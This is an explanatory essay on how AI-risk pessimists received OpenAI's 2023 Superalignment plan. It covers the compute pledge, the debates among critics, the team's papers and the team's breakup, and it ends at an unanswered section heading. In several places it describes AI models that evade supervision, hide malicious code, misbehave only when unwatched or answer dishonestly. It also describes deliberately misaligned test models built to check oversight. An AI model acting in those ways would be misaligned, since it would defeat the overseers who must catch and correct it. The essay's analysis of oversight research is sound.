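# How AI-risk pessimists received OpenAI's superalignment announcement of July 2023

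## What did OpenAI announce in July 2023, and who responded?

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced Superalignment, a research programme to find out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI put a new team in charge and allowed four years for the work. The name combines "superintelligence", the term for such systems, with "alignment", which means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend.

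The announcement drew close attention from AI-risk pessimists, people who think advanced AI, on its present course, is likely to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control. They had argued for years that nobody knew how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, publicly agreed with them and in the same post proposed a solution that many of them expected to fail.

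Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever signed the post and were to lead the team together. Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, had joined in early 2021 from the AI laboratory DeepMind, where he had worked on training AI systems from human judgements. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Leike left in May 2024, accusing the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and OpenAI has since disbanded the team, as TIME reported.

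### The problem as OpenAI stated it

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence could help solve many of the world's most important problems but could also lead to human disempowerment or extinction. They granted that it seemed far off but believed it could arrive by the end of the decade. They gave no probabilities for any of these possibilities. In a footnote, they explained that they focused on superintelligence rather than AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks) because they were unsure how fast the technology would develop and so chose the harder target.

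They then admitted that OpenAI had no way to steer or control such a system. The standard method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers and pick the ones they prefer, and training pushes the model towards answers like those. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike explained the difficulty to Rob Wiblin, head of research at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, using the example of computer code. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was not smart enough to hide a malicious component in a program without a reader spotting it, but a later model might be.

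Leike also raised a subtler problem with RLHF. The method penalises the mistakes that human judges find. A model could learn from this to avoid mistakes, or only to avoid the ones people notice, and the judges cannot easily tell which it has learned. OpenAI therefore stated flatly in the post that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". It added in another footnote that models might also generalise less favourably once in use, or become able to detect and undermine supervision during training.

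### The plan, step by step

Leike and Sutskever wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and make sure that this AI was itself aligned. OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of compute (processing power) and use it to align stronger systems, step by step, up to superintelligence.

In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described "human-level" automation as handing over one type of task after another while people concentrated on whatever was left, rather than as building an artificial colleague. If people still have to do one percent of the work by hand, output can grow at most about a hundredfold, so he wanted machines to take on 99 or even 99.9 percent of the tasks. Some of these tasks are ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing and running the code for an experiment, which Leike expected the rest of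 the industry to automate in any case. His team would try to automate the harder part, which is deciding which experiments are worth running in a field whose experts disagree about what is promising. OpenAI had already tried GPT-4 on alignment research, and he reported that it was not smart enough to be very useful.

Leike assumed that others, not the team, would build a smarter model. He asked how to get such a model to do alignment research as its users wished, and how they could know whether to trust it. The post divides this work into training, validation and stress tests.

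The training would rely on scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people judge AI work that is too hard for them to judge unaided. In the simplest version, a second model writes a critique of what the first one produced. If the critique points to a bug in a program, the human judge only has to confirm that the bug is real, which is much easier than finding it. Some tasks would remain too hard for people to supervise even with this help, so OpenAI also wanted to understand and control generalization, which is how what a model learns on tasks that people can supervise carries over to tasks that they cannot.

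Validation means checking whether the training worked. It included an automated search for problematic behaviour, which OpenAI classed under "robustness", and automated interpretability, the use of AI to examine a neural network's inner workings, in this case for signs of trouble. OpenAI had published an early attempt at automated interpretability that same year, using GPT-4 to explain what single neurons do in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Leike conceded to Filan that the explanations were generally not very good. But he insisted that developers must keep their validation methods separate from their training methods, because a model trained on the validation methods can pass them without being aligned.

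The most unusual item was the stress tests, which the post calls adversarial testing. The team would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its techniques detect them. This sounds alarming, and Leike agreed that it called for care. He had harmless goals in mind. For example, the team might train a model to run a pointless Python command whenever nobody seemed to be looking, then see whether the checks exposed it. He compared this to paying someone to get past an office building's guards and then just shake your hand.

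The large-scale use of compute would come after all this. Leike did not expect the first automated researchers to start on superintelligence right away. They would work on aligning the next version of themselves, which would bring more brainpower to aligning the version after that. The plan was fairly specific about its first stage, but Leike did not know what the final method would look like and did not think anyone did. He hoped it might include some formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system has a given property.

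### What would count as success

OpenAI said it aimed to solve the "core technical challenges" of superintelligence alignment in four years, by mid-2027. Leike confirmed to Filan that this meant aligning superintelligence itself, and that the automated researcher was a means of doing so. He took "technical" to cover only the problem of aligning one AI system with one set of human values. He thought that for the future to go well, somebody also had to work out whose values those should be and how to prevent people from misusing a powerful, obedient system. The post also mentions a need for new governance institutions, but assigns none of that work to the team.

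According to footnote C of the announcement, finding a method that works would not be enough; the team would also have to persuade "the machine learning and safety community" that it had done so. If it fell short of very high confidence, the team hoped its findings would still let everyone plan accordingly. In the interview, Leike said he wanted outsiders to assess the result because it is easy to convince yourself of things you have an incentive to believe, and a team inside OpenAI is not independent of OpenAI.

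On paper, this footnote meant that OpenAI could not declare the problem solved without convincing the pessimists, since many of them belong to the safety community by any ordinary definition. But OpenAI did not define the community or say how much of the community it would have to convince, and members already disagreed about how hard the problem was.

OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date. People immediately disputed how much the pledge was worth, and according to half a dozen sources who spoke to Fortune (2024), the team never received the compute. Most of the ideas were not new. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) lists the pillars of the company's earlier approach as training AI with human feedback, training AI to assist human evaluation, and training AI to do alignment research. The new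 plan continued all three, and most of the old alignment team joined the new one. The deadline and the scale of the promised resources were new, and Sutskever had now made the problem his core research focus.

### Who responded, and where

Most of the reactions that still matter appeared on Twitter (now X). Others were comments on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed the dangers of AI for many years, and on the related Effective Altruism Forum. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) went through the announcement line by line, then collected dozens of other people's posts and added his own remarks between them. Leike answered critics on Twitter and in the LessWrong comments, and wrote a long reply under Mowshowitz's article.

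The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the oldest of the pessimist camps. Yudkowsky has done more than almost anyone to spread the view that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. His recorded response was to ask Leike how the team would know if it was failing, or not making progress fast enough. Mowshowitz's compilation includes nothing else from MIRI.

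The rationalists, a loose community that grew up around LessWrong, are close to MIRI in outlook. Mowshowitz, one of the community's most prolific commentators, welcomed the commitment but thought the plan very unlikely to work. He also objected when Leike wrote on X that alignment is "fundamentally a machine learning problem", because he thought it needed many other skills too. Leike replied that his statement had been too strong and he regretted it, but maintained that some core parts of the problem do belong to machine learning. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought OpenAI was underrating the difficulty of the problem and expected the company's culture to pull the team towards commercially useful work.

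Other respondents wanted OpenAI to stop, or at least to promise that it would. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, demanded a binding commitment to abandon capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more able rather than better aligned) if the team had not solved alignment after four years. Liron Shapira, the founder of Relationship Hero, argued in an opinion piece for The Information that OpenAI should pause, though on X he had called the announcement awesome and more than he expected. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI-safety company Conjecture, also had a mixed response. He thought that Leike and Sutskever sincerely cared about the problem, but he told Reuters, in a remark Mowshowitz quoted, that he did not think their plan "particularly good or safe".

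Other critics wished the effort well and shared more of its assumptions. Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment research at OpenAI and devised one of the methods of scalable oversight, agreed with most of Leike's high-level claims but was more afraid of letting AI systems judge each other's actions by their results. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, doubted that there was a single alignment problem for a team to solve once and for all, but she welcomed efforts to plan ahead. Jeffrey Ladish thought the resources were a strong signal but that the plan did not address the most dangerous ways it could fail. Alex Lawsen was the most positive of the four and said the plan looked close to ideal for a post of that length. Not all of them are full pessimists, but they are included because they argued with the pessimists from shared assumptions.

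Others rejected that premise. *What experts make of OpenAI’s efforts to tackle ‘superintelligence’* (Capelouto, 2023), published on the day of the announcement, cited Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, who argues that talk of future superintelligence distracts from the need to regulate existing AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, does not expect AI to cause extinction, but he too thought that nobody could simply "solve" alignment, least of all in four years. He compared it to jet engine safety, which engineers achieve through continuous refinement.

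The people on record chose to post, and those on X are mostly the ones Mowshowitz read and thought worth quoting, so their responses don't amount to a survey. Mowshowitz took part in the argument himself, and he condensed some exchanges, including a long one with Leahy, to a sentence or two in brackets. He reported that people who understood the problem had little hope for the plan, but added that his sample was "obviously biased". Leahy went further and claimed that almost every alignment researcher he knew, apart from those at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, could see the plan's obvious flaws. Richard Ngo, also in the thread, answered that opinion within the alignment community varied very widely and that most machine-learning researchers did not expect misalignment to be a problem at all. Mowshowitz disputed that last point with a survey in which only 4 percent of respondents had called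 alignment "not a real problem". But the survey figures he cited concerned the importance of the problem, and none of the three counted who thought OpenAI's plan would work.

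## What did the critics praise?

Many people who thought the plan was unlikely to work still liked the announcement, and a few were delighted. Their reaction makes more sense given how little anyone was doing about the problem before July 2023.

### A low baseline

In an essay earlier that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner had guessed that at least 100,000 people worldwide did machine-learning research. He cited a recent estimate of 300 full-time researchers in technical AI safety, which he found plausible on a generous count. OpenAI had about 400 staff, of whom about seven worked on what he called scalable alignment, meaning the alignment of systems too capable for people to supervise. He added that these seven were not the company's most celebrated researchers. He didn't think this showed bad faith. OpenAI would have loved to hire more people, he wrote, but few great researchers were working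 on the problem.

The research also disappointed him. He reviewed the main lines of work and found very little that addressed the core difficulty and might solve it within five years. The nearest thing to a plausible plan, in his view, was to use partly aligned AI systems to help supervise and align stronger ones, which was roughly OpenAI's approach. He thought it might work, but he found it embarrassing that the field had nothing better, and said it should be the fallback rather than the main plan. He wanted billion-dollar projects with the urgency of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

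Aschenbrenner expected alignment to prove solvable, so he was not one of the pessimists. He argued that the lack of progress so far meant little because so few people had seriously tried. By July he had joined the effort, and OpenAI credited him as a contributor from the Superalignment team. The plan still centered on the approach he had called a fallback, but a co-founder now led it and OpenAI had promised it a large amount of compute.

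One LessWrong commenter thought the plan was dangerous, but the announcement changed their assumption that OpenAI neither respected nor empowered its alignment team.

### The admissions

Mowshowitz first covered the news in that week's issue of his newsletter, *AI #19*. He called the pledge "serious firepower" but could not yet tell whether the effort might work, was hopeless, was hopeless at first but could change, or was really a push for more capable AI under another name. He then went through the announcement section by section and gave the introduction an A+.

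OpenAI earned the grade mostly for its candour. It had named human extinction as a possible result of the technology it was trying to build, and had said that aligning a superintelligence was a harder and different problem from aligning current models. Mowshowitz was especially pleased that OpenAI wrote that its techniques "will not scale" rather than "may not". A company can reasonably carry on and see what happens if its methods might scale, but if they will not, success in making ChatGPT behave is poor evidence about superintelligence, as the pessimists had been arguing. He also noticed that OpenAI called alignment necessary without claiming that it would be enough. His one complaint about the introduction was that a footnote said other assumptions "could" also break down, where he would have written "will".

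On LessWrong, one commenter thought OpenAI's announcement was the frankest official statement about extinction risk from any company trying to build AGI. Another called the news "incredible" and had not felt so hopeful in a long time. The compute and the prospect of a properly sized team encouraged this commenter more than the wording did, and they knew of no clearer sign that a major AI company was "actually going to try not to kill everyone".

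Sammy Martin rated the plan as an improvement on current practice, using his own ten-level scale of how hard alignment might be. A method rated at a given level should succeed if the problem is no harder than that. In a comment on *AI #19*, he put current practice at about 2.5 and the new plan at about 6.5, a figure he called unscientific. He thought a plan at that level would solve the problem "in many possible worlds", but warned that if it failed, it would make the problem look solved while also advancing capabilities.

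Shapira instead praised OpenAI for setting itself a public standard. In a post that Mowshowitz collected, he pointed out that the company had thereby exposed itself to accusations of failing to meet it. Nobody had forced it to do so. This commitment is a better reason for approval than the wording alone, because outsiders can hold a company to a deadline more easily than to an admission of danger.

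### A separate team, with Sutskever on it

OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing work on problems with current products, such as misuse, bias and disinformation. This mattered to people worried about extinction because "alignment" had also come to mean stopping a chatbot from saying offensive things, and a company could present a more polite chatbot as progress on preventing extinction.

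Lawsen didn't love the name "superalignment" but was glad that it clearly distinguished the new work from the old, and that the new work would not replace the old. Shapira replied that what OpenAI had been calling alignment "wasn't what we needed to stay alive", but that superalignment sounded as though it was, if it worked. Nat McAleese, a member of the new team, wrote on X that this was "the notkilleveryoneism team", a half-joking term for work to stop AI from killing everyone, as opposed to AI safety in general. Mowshowitz thought McAleese had said all the right things, though without discussing the plan.

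He approved of the separation, responding "Yes, exactly." Mhairi Aitken had complained that same week that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms. He rejected that complaint because he saw no conflict between the two kinds of work. He expected companies to spend a good deal on addressing everyday harms anyway, because it is in their commercial interest. If he is right about that, the work on superintelligence has the greater need for its own team.

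Sutskever's move also addressed Aschenbrenner's remark that OpenAI's alignment researchers were not its most celebrated ones. Some were unsure whether his temperament suited the work. A poster called Simeon hoped he would write down his core assumptions in a form that evidence could refute. Sherjil Ozair replied that Sutskever does not work that way. By Ozair's account, he believes all problems are solvable, tries every viable approach and is slow to declare any of them a failure. Ozair compared this to Steve Jobs's "reality distortion field" and argued that doing hard things takes irrationality.

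Mowshowitz disagreed that Sutskever's way of working was irrational. He thought it perfectly rational to treat a problem worth attempting as solvable and to shift attention towards whichever approaches look promising. He didn't know whether Sutskever could also do the rigorous, step-by-step reasoning that he thought alignment required. On balance, though, the description of Sutskever sounded to him like someone you would want in charge of an important project.

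### Changing course, sharing results and testing on bad models

OpenAI said it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially". This was perhaps the most useful sentence in the post for anyone who thought the first plan could not work, and Mowshowitz wrote that it gave him hope. A team that notices its failure and tries something else is, as he put it, still in the game. But OpenAI had so far only stated an intention, and other readers wanted evidence. One LessWrong commenter objected that the company had shown no sign of being able to abandon its approach, or even to recognise that the approach was doomed.

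Mowshowitz called the promise to share results broadly "Excellent." He took it as a strong indication that OpenAI meant the work to prevent catastrophe, since a company tends to keep commercially valuable research to itself. He also saw a risk that if the team's findings made AI more capable, publishing them would speed up everyone's AI development, and it would be hard to know what to hold back.

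The promise was also relevant to an argument among the commenters. The hopeful one had wanted DeepMind and Anthropic to "leapfrog" OpenAI. Another replied that companies competing over superalignment would be a bad sign, because competitors hide their techniques and are slow to admit that a rival's are better. The answer was that everyone is better off if the first superintelligence is aligned, so secrecy gains companies little, and they might usefully compete to look responsible, if only to attract recruits. OpenAI had said it regarded contributing to the safety of other companies' models as an important part of its work, so its stated position favored cooperation.

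Some people who worry about AI risk defended the part of the research plan that sounded most dangerous, the proposal to train misaligned models on purpose. One LessWrong commenter thought it was bad if OpenAI meant it, and feared that a deliberately misaligned model could do more damage than an ordinary one if it escaped. Others called it a great idea, arguing that without such models researchers would keep collecting techniques with no way to find out whether they work. One defender suggested building an AI that tries to answer questions dishonestly and then seeing whether its overseers catch it.

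Someone compared deliberately training misaligned models to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Defenders replied that most such pathogens would never appear if nobody made them, whereas misaligned AI will appear by default. This reply is strongest for people who are already pessimists. One defender more or less conceded that the comparison is much more convincing if you think misalignment is unlikely to arise unless somebody creates it. Mowshowitz favoured the tests on current, harmless systems but doubted that anyone would know for certain when the models had stopped being harmless.

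### Good effort, bad plan

Mowshowitz ended his review of the section on the automated alignment researcher, the plan's central idea, with "very high marks", although his comment on the idea itself began "Oh no." He thought that such a system would itself be an AGI, that flaws in its alignment would probably carry over to its successors, and that the approach was unlikely to work. But he already knew that OpenAI had chosen this approach, and given that choice, he thought the new details and resources and the willingness to revise were as good as anyone could expect.

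On X, Lawsen was "really, really happy" with the plan as a few sentences in a blog post, but Habryka thought it looked like little more than hoping the AI would figure it out. Lawsen asked Habryka what OpenAI could have written at about that length to reassure him. Habryka said OpenAI could have helped by admitting that success would be extremely hard to recognise, and that AI could become dangerous long before it was useful for safety research. But he doubted that any short post could have satisfied him. He thought the hard parts of alignment are the ones people are still too confused about to describe briefly, and asked what blog post Einstein should have written before he came up with relativity.

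That seems to me a fair answer to Lawsen's question, but also a concession to him, since it means we can learn little from the post's brevity about whether the team understood the problem. Even Habryka called the post a "marginally positive update", meaning it had slightly improved his opinion of OpenAI.

Some of the praise was tactical. Mowshowitz opened his round-up of reactions by asking whether everyone could agree on "positive reinforcement", and he wanted OpenAI to have good incentives and an easy way to go in the right direction. Critics who give a company no credit for a costly step teach it that such steps are pointless. Wiblin similarly suggested that people who disagree about the size or kind of risk could still agree that the effort was a good thing. Neither reason for praise depends on the odds of success, so this praise is not evidence of support for the plan.

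Mowshowitz's opinion improved further after Leike replied to him that his team's job was to align the automated researcher, not to build it. In *AI #21*, Mowshowitz called this "a huge positive update", because essentially everyone he knew had assumed that OpenAI meant, at least in part, to build the researcher. He described the reply as the best comment his blog had ever received and said it lowered his "p(doom)", his estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. He still held most of his technical doubts.

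### Should a critic take the job?

Although OpenAI was hiring, Mowshowitz told experienced people to look first at the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million and urgently needed staff. Its head was Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI". According to the government's notice, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Mowshowitz thought the government would probably get only one attempt at such a project, because opponents would use a failure to block the next one.

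Mowshowitz's advice to people who didn't suit the taskforce depended on their current work. For those working on capabilities at an AI company, he described the new team as an excellent way out, with similar pay and no loss of resources or interesting work. He considered the lack of a safety culture one of OpenAI's biggest failures and hoped the right recruits might begin to build one.

He was more cautious about encouraging people already in alignment research to join, although most of those he asked were in favour. He thought the job made more sense for someone who could resist pressure and steer colleagues away from bad plans, or whose ideas needed a great deal of compute. It made less sense for someone who could run their own organisation, or who doubted they could stand firm inside a large one. He said anyone who joined should be ready to quit. When a reader asked whether strong technical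 disagreement ruled a person out, the answer in the thread was that someone without other very good options should apply anyway, state the disagreement openly, promise to stay loud about it and see whether OpenAI still made an offer.

### Candour as a confession

Some readers took the same admissions as evidence against OpenAI, which was still trying to build more capable AI. They thought anyone who believed what the company had just written about the danger had a strong reason to stop.

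One LessWrong commenter had grown steadily more impressed with OpenAI during 2023. The company had let outside researchers test GPT-4 before its release and had argued for regulation in Congress, and the commenter did not think any of this was cynical. The commenter thought OpenAI was possibly the best of the companies that might have been "recklessly racing to build a doomsday device", but that it was still racing, and that its good statements and commitments were "costly fluff" unless it had a workable plan. Geoffrey Miller was harsher, and told OpenAI that its safety talk was "vacuous PR" without a binding promise to stop.

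In a reply to Aschenbrenner's essay, one writer had already made a broader version of this complaint. The writer agreed with about 80 percent of the essay but not with the claim that alignment is solvable, and argued that alignment research looks just promising enough to encourage companies to charge ahead and to persuade politicians and the public that clever people have the problem under control. If so, a well-funded and sincere team could do harm simply by being reassuring. The argument depends on alignment being unsolvable, or at least much harder than the research makes it look, and not all pessimists would accept the writer's reasons for believing that. Those reasons rested largely on how deeply people's values and interests conflict, whereas Leike's team was trying to align one system with one set of values.

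Another commenter, replying to Christiano on LessWrong, suggested that the burden of proof should morally fall on the companies, although in practice it fell on critics, who could stop the companies only by producing strong enough arguments. The commenter thought a company ought to have much stronger theoretical foundations before trying to build a human-level alignment researcher in four years. If the approach failed, the world would have either an unaligned AGI or the means to build one very soon, with no way to align it.

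## Was the promise of 20 percent of compute a sign of good faith?

The pledge of compute made OpenAI's announcement believable to some readers, because handing over a fifth of its computers is harder for a company than saying that it takes extinction seriously. AI companies train and run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that were scarce in 2023. While a safety team is using a chip, nobody can use it to train or run a product.

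A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would not do it. A pledge of compute is a costly signal only if the company wants the chips for something else and actually gives them up. Critics soon argued about how much OpenAI was sacrificing. Whether it had handed over the chips became a public question only in May 2024, when the team broke up.

### What the sentence promised

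OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" limit the pledge to compute the company had secured by July 2023. In his line-by-line reading, Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's compute would inevitably grow, so the pledge would amount to less than a fifth of what it had later. When Danielle Fong joked on X that she was allocating 20 percent of her own computational resources to "gf superalignment", he asked whether she meant her current resources or her future ones. He still wrote "Bravo" because the amount was far above anyone's expectations, although he thought OpenAI would probably have to commit more in time.

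Other people often dropped the qualification. Leike kept it in his post, which says that OpenAI was committing 20 percent of "its compute to date". But his colleague McAleese, inviting applications to the team, wrote of "20% of all of OpenAI's compute" and the huge number of GPUs per person this would mean. Shapira wrote "20% of its compute resources" in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. Fortune (2024) kept the qualification when it reported the departure of the team's leaders, describing a share of OpenAI's "existing computing resources", while Tech Brew, looking back in 2026, wrote of "a fifth of its computing power". Anyone who saw only the short versions could easily think OpenAI had promised a fifth of all the compute it would ever own, which would have been a far larger promise.

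The original sentence also lacks most of what an auditor would need. It does not define "secured", which might cover only the chips already running, or also capacity that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received. It also dedicates the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" rather than to the Superalignment team. In the next sentence, OpenAI calls the new team its "chief basic research bet" but says it expects many other teams to contribute, through to deployment. OpenAI could therefore have counted some of those teams' work towards the total. Most people, apparently including McAleese, talked as if the compute belonged to the Superalignment team.

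The schedule was just as unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the amount. The team did not know whether to expect 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth.

These are very different promises. On the most natural reading, 20 percent each year means that OpenAI would use a fifth of the July 2023 chips for alignment for four years. Five percent each year means a twentieth of them, or a quarter as much computing. If OpenAI had meant to deliver most of it in the fourth year, from July 2026 to July 2027, nobody could show before then that it had missed its target.

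### How quickly a fixed amount shrinks

The figures below are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI. They show what share of the company's total capacity a fixed block of compute would make up if the total grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. One column starts from a fifth of the July 2023 capacity and the other from a twentieth, to match two of the readings that Kahn's source described.

| Years after the pledge | Total capacity (July 2023 = 1) | Share if the block starts at 20% | Share if the block starts at 5% |
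|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 6.25 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 39.1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

In this example, 20 percent of the company's compute shrinks to 0.5 percent even though OpenAI takes back no chips. If capacity grows smoothly, the larger block supplies only about 2 percent of all the computing available to OpenAI over the four years. If capacity only doubled each year, the block would still fall to 1.25 percent by the end.

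The pledge fits badly with the timing of the research plan. OpenAI would need the most compute at the end, once it had an automated researcher to run, but by then the amount fixed in 2023 would be a smaller share of the company's total compute than at any earlier point. This is a good reason to think, as Mowshowitz did, that OpenAI would have had to go well beyond the pledge for its plan to work.

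The pledge could still be large in absolute terms. Leike called it the largest investment in alignment ever made, and said it was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total so far. He gave no figures, and the announcement does not state OpenAI's capacity, so readers could not check his claim. It is plausible, though, because only a few hundred people worked in the field, and Mowshowitz remarked that nobody had ever devoted industrial levels of compute to alignment. But previous spending was easy to exceed, and Leike was describing a promise as an investment, so his comparison would come true only as OpenAI delivered the compute. He was also inviting applicants to help research how best to spend it, so the team had evidently not yet decided how to use it all.

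### Was OpenAI giving anything up?

Jeffrey Ladish saw the pledge as a sign of good faith. He wrote on X that people often asked whether OpenAI was only offering lip service, and that this specific commitment of resources was a strong signal. The pledge seems to have improved his opinion of the company's intentions more than of its plan. He had criticised OpenAI's research approach before the announcement, and said that the project and some strong statements from Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had since moved him slightly in its favour.

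Habryka replied, "Wait, it is?" and argued that AI models were already less commercially useful because they were hard to steer. A chatbot that ignores instructions is a worse product, so even a company that cared only about revenue would pay for better ways to control its models. If so, the pledge made short-term economic sense and was little evidence of anything else.

Ladish agreed that the pledge was not a costly signal if OpenAI was merely relabelling its work on RLHF, already the standard way to make chatbots behave. But he expected other teams to handle RLHF while the new one worked on scalable oversight and other things. The signal would be weaker if scalable oversight also turned out to be useful in the short term, but he wasn't sure that it would.

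Habryka then offered to bet that the team's work would look "pretty immediately economically useful" and that OpenAI would largely confine the team to work of that kind. Ladish was inclined to take the other side and suggested asking Leike.

Leike answered that some of the work, such as scalable oversight, would be useful right away. He said the team was not trying to avoid useful work, but most of what it did, including interpretability and generalization, probably would not be immediately useful. He wanted to put progress on the problem first. Habryka said he hoped so and was glad of the stated intention, but he did not trust Leike enough to take him at his word. Nobody set terms for settling the bet in the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced.

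Mowshowitz thought Leike had given two right answers. He wrote that turning down research because it might make money would be perverse, and that he would not ask even OpenAI to do it. But he shared Habryka's worry that people inside a company tend to pick a commercially useful option once it is available, whether or not it makes sense. It may therefore be better to rule out such options unless you are certain you want them.

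Leike's earlier essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gave Habryka's argument some support. Leike argued that everyone developing AGI has an incentive to align it with themselves, and therefore to spend resources on alignment. If so, a selfish company might make the same pledge as a public-spirited one, and the pledge would not help anyone tell them apart.

Mowshowitz rejected the premise. He argued that self-interest would produce far too little alignment research, because a company that develops AGI gets the benefits, including those of being first, but bears only a small fraction of the loss if the AGI kills everyone. On that view, a company that really spent a fifth of its compute on alignment would be doing more than self-interest required, and Ladish would be right about the signal.

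Research can also be both profitable and important. Paul Christiano, discussing methods that split up hard tasks or make AI systems debate each other, asked whether alignment researchers needed to work on them or should leave them to capabilities researchers. Such methods mainly aim to turn compute into better intelligence without compromising alignment, and he thought everyone would naturally be interested in that. But he also thought success at it was one of the major factors in whether AI kills us. So Habryka could have won his bet even if the team had worked on the right problems. A win would only have shown that the team's choice of problems was weak evidence of OpenAI's motives.

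### What the team published

The team had about ten months. Its best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came out in December 2023 with Collin Burns as lead author. The researchers used a weaker model to teach a stronger one, which Kahn loosely describes as getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. They had a model of roughly GPT-2's ability label training examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. The weak model stood in for the people who would one day have to supervise a superintelligence.

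GPT-4 did better on the tasks than its teacher, though usually not as well as it would have with correct labels. On standard language tasks, an improved training method closed much of that gap. The results were much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, the kind of judgement RLHF depends on.

Mowshowitz had asked for something very like this in July. He wrote that if he were pursuing OpenAI's step-by-step plan, he would first try to get a less capable system to align a more capable one. The team did not quite do that, since it measured performance on tasks rather than whether GPT-4 had taken on anyone's goals. But it did choose to test one of its plan's central assumptions.

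OpenAI published two other notable papers from the group in June 2024, after the team had disbanded. One was *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an interpretability paper led by Leo Gao. The researchers trained a second network to break down GPT-4's internal activity into millions of separate patterns, hoping that people could recognise what each one stood for. They could interpret many of the patterns, but by no means all.

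McAleese led the other paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. His group trained a model to write critiques of code produced by ChatGPT. For code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those written by people in most cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it did so less often than the model alone.

The critique model fits Habryka's prediction well. Finding bugs is valuable to any company that sells a coding assistant, and OpenAI said it was starting to use such models to help people rate ChatGPT's answers. But Leike had said in advance that scalable oversight would be useful at once. The other two papers are on generalization and interpretability, which he had said were unlikely to be useful so soon, and neither offered an obvious way to improve a product in 2024. Training good models on cheap, unreliable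 labels might eventually save a business money, but Habryka had said "immediately".

Leike's forecast about the team's choice of topics therefore held up better than Habryka's expectation that OpenAI's culture would push the team towards profitable research. However, three papers are a small sample, and they only represent projects for which the team had enough chips. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute had stymied the team's more ambitious ideas. According to these accounts, the team kept its unprofitable topics but struggled to get the resources for them.

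### How the team came apart

Sutskever's involvement lasted less than five months. On 17 November 2023 he and other members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Hundreds of employees threatened to quit, and within days Sutskever signed a petition asking for Altman's return. As a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, he called this reversal a "Hail Mary" and said he had felt that the company would otherwise be destroyed, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026).

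He also testified that, in the year before the dismissal, he had begun compiling evidence of what he saw as Altman's dishonesty. Superalignment was announced during that year, so at roughly the same time, one of the pledge's two signatories was losing trust in the chief executive whose company would have to honour it.

Altman got his job back and Sutskever lost his seat on the board. According to some reports, Sutskever went on leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this. They said that he never returned to work and that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's research and no part in directing it. They also said he had been the only person on the team with enough political capital inside OpenAI to argue successfully for its compute. His presence had been one of the main reasons to believe that the company would prioritize the work, and he was absent for more than half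 of the team's existence.

He and Leike both left in the middle of May 2024. Leike explained his departure on X. Besides complaining about "shiny products", he wrote that for some months his team had been "sailing against the wind", that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and that it had become harder and harder to get the research done. Goldman (2024) records that he ended the thread by asking OpenAI's employees to act with the gravitas their work called for and telling them he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed. Leike had earlier tried to reassure Habryka, who had doubted the company's culture from the start, but was now criticising that culture himself.

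OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. The company presented this as a reorganisation. According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, it said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm instead of keeping them apart. This arrangement has some merit, since people who work next to the teams building new models may find it easier to influence them. The July 2023 announcement had also said that many teams would contribute. But even Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

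Many of the researchers left OpenAI. By late August, Fortune (2024) had listed Burns, Yuri Burda, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu, Steven Bills and several others among the safety researchers who had gone. Burns and Burda had both been on the team when OpenAI announced it.

### Did OpenAI deliver the compute?

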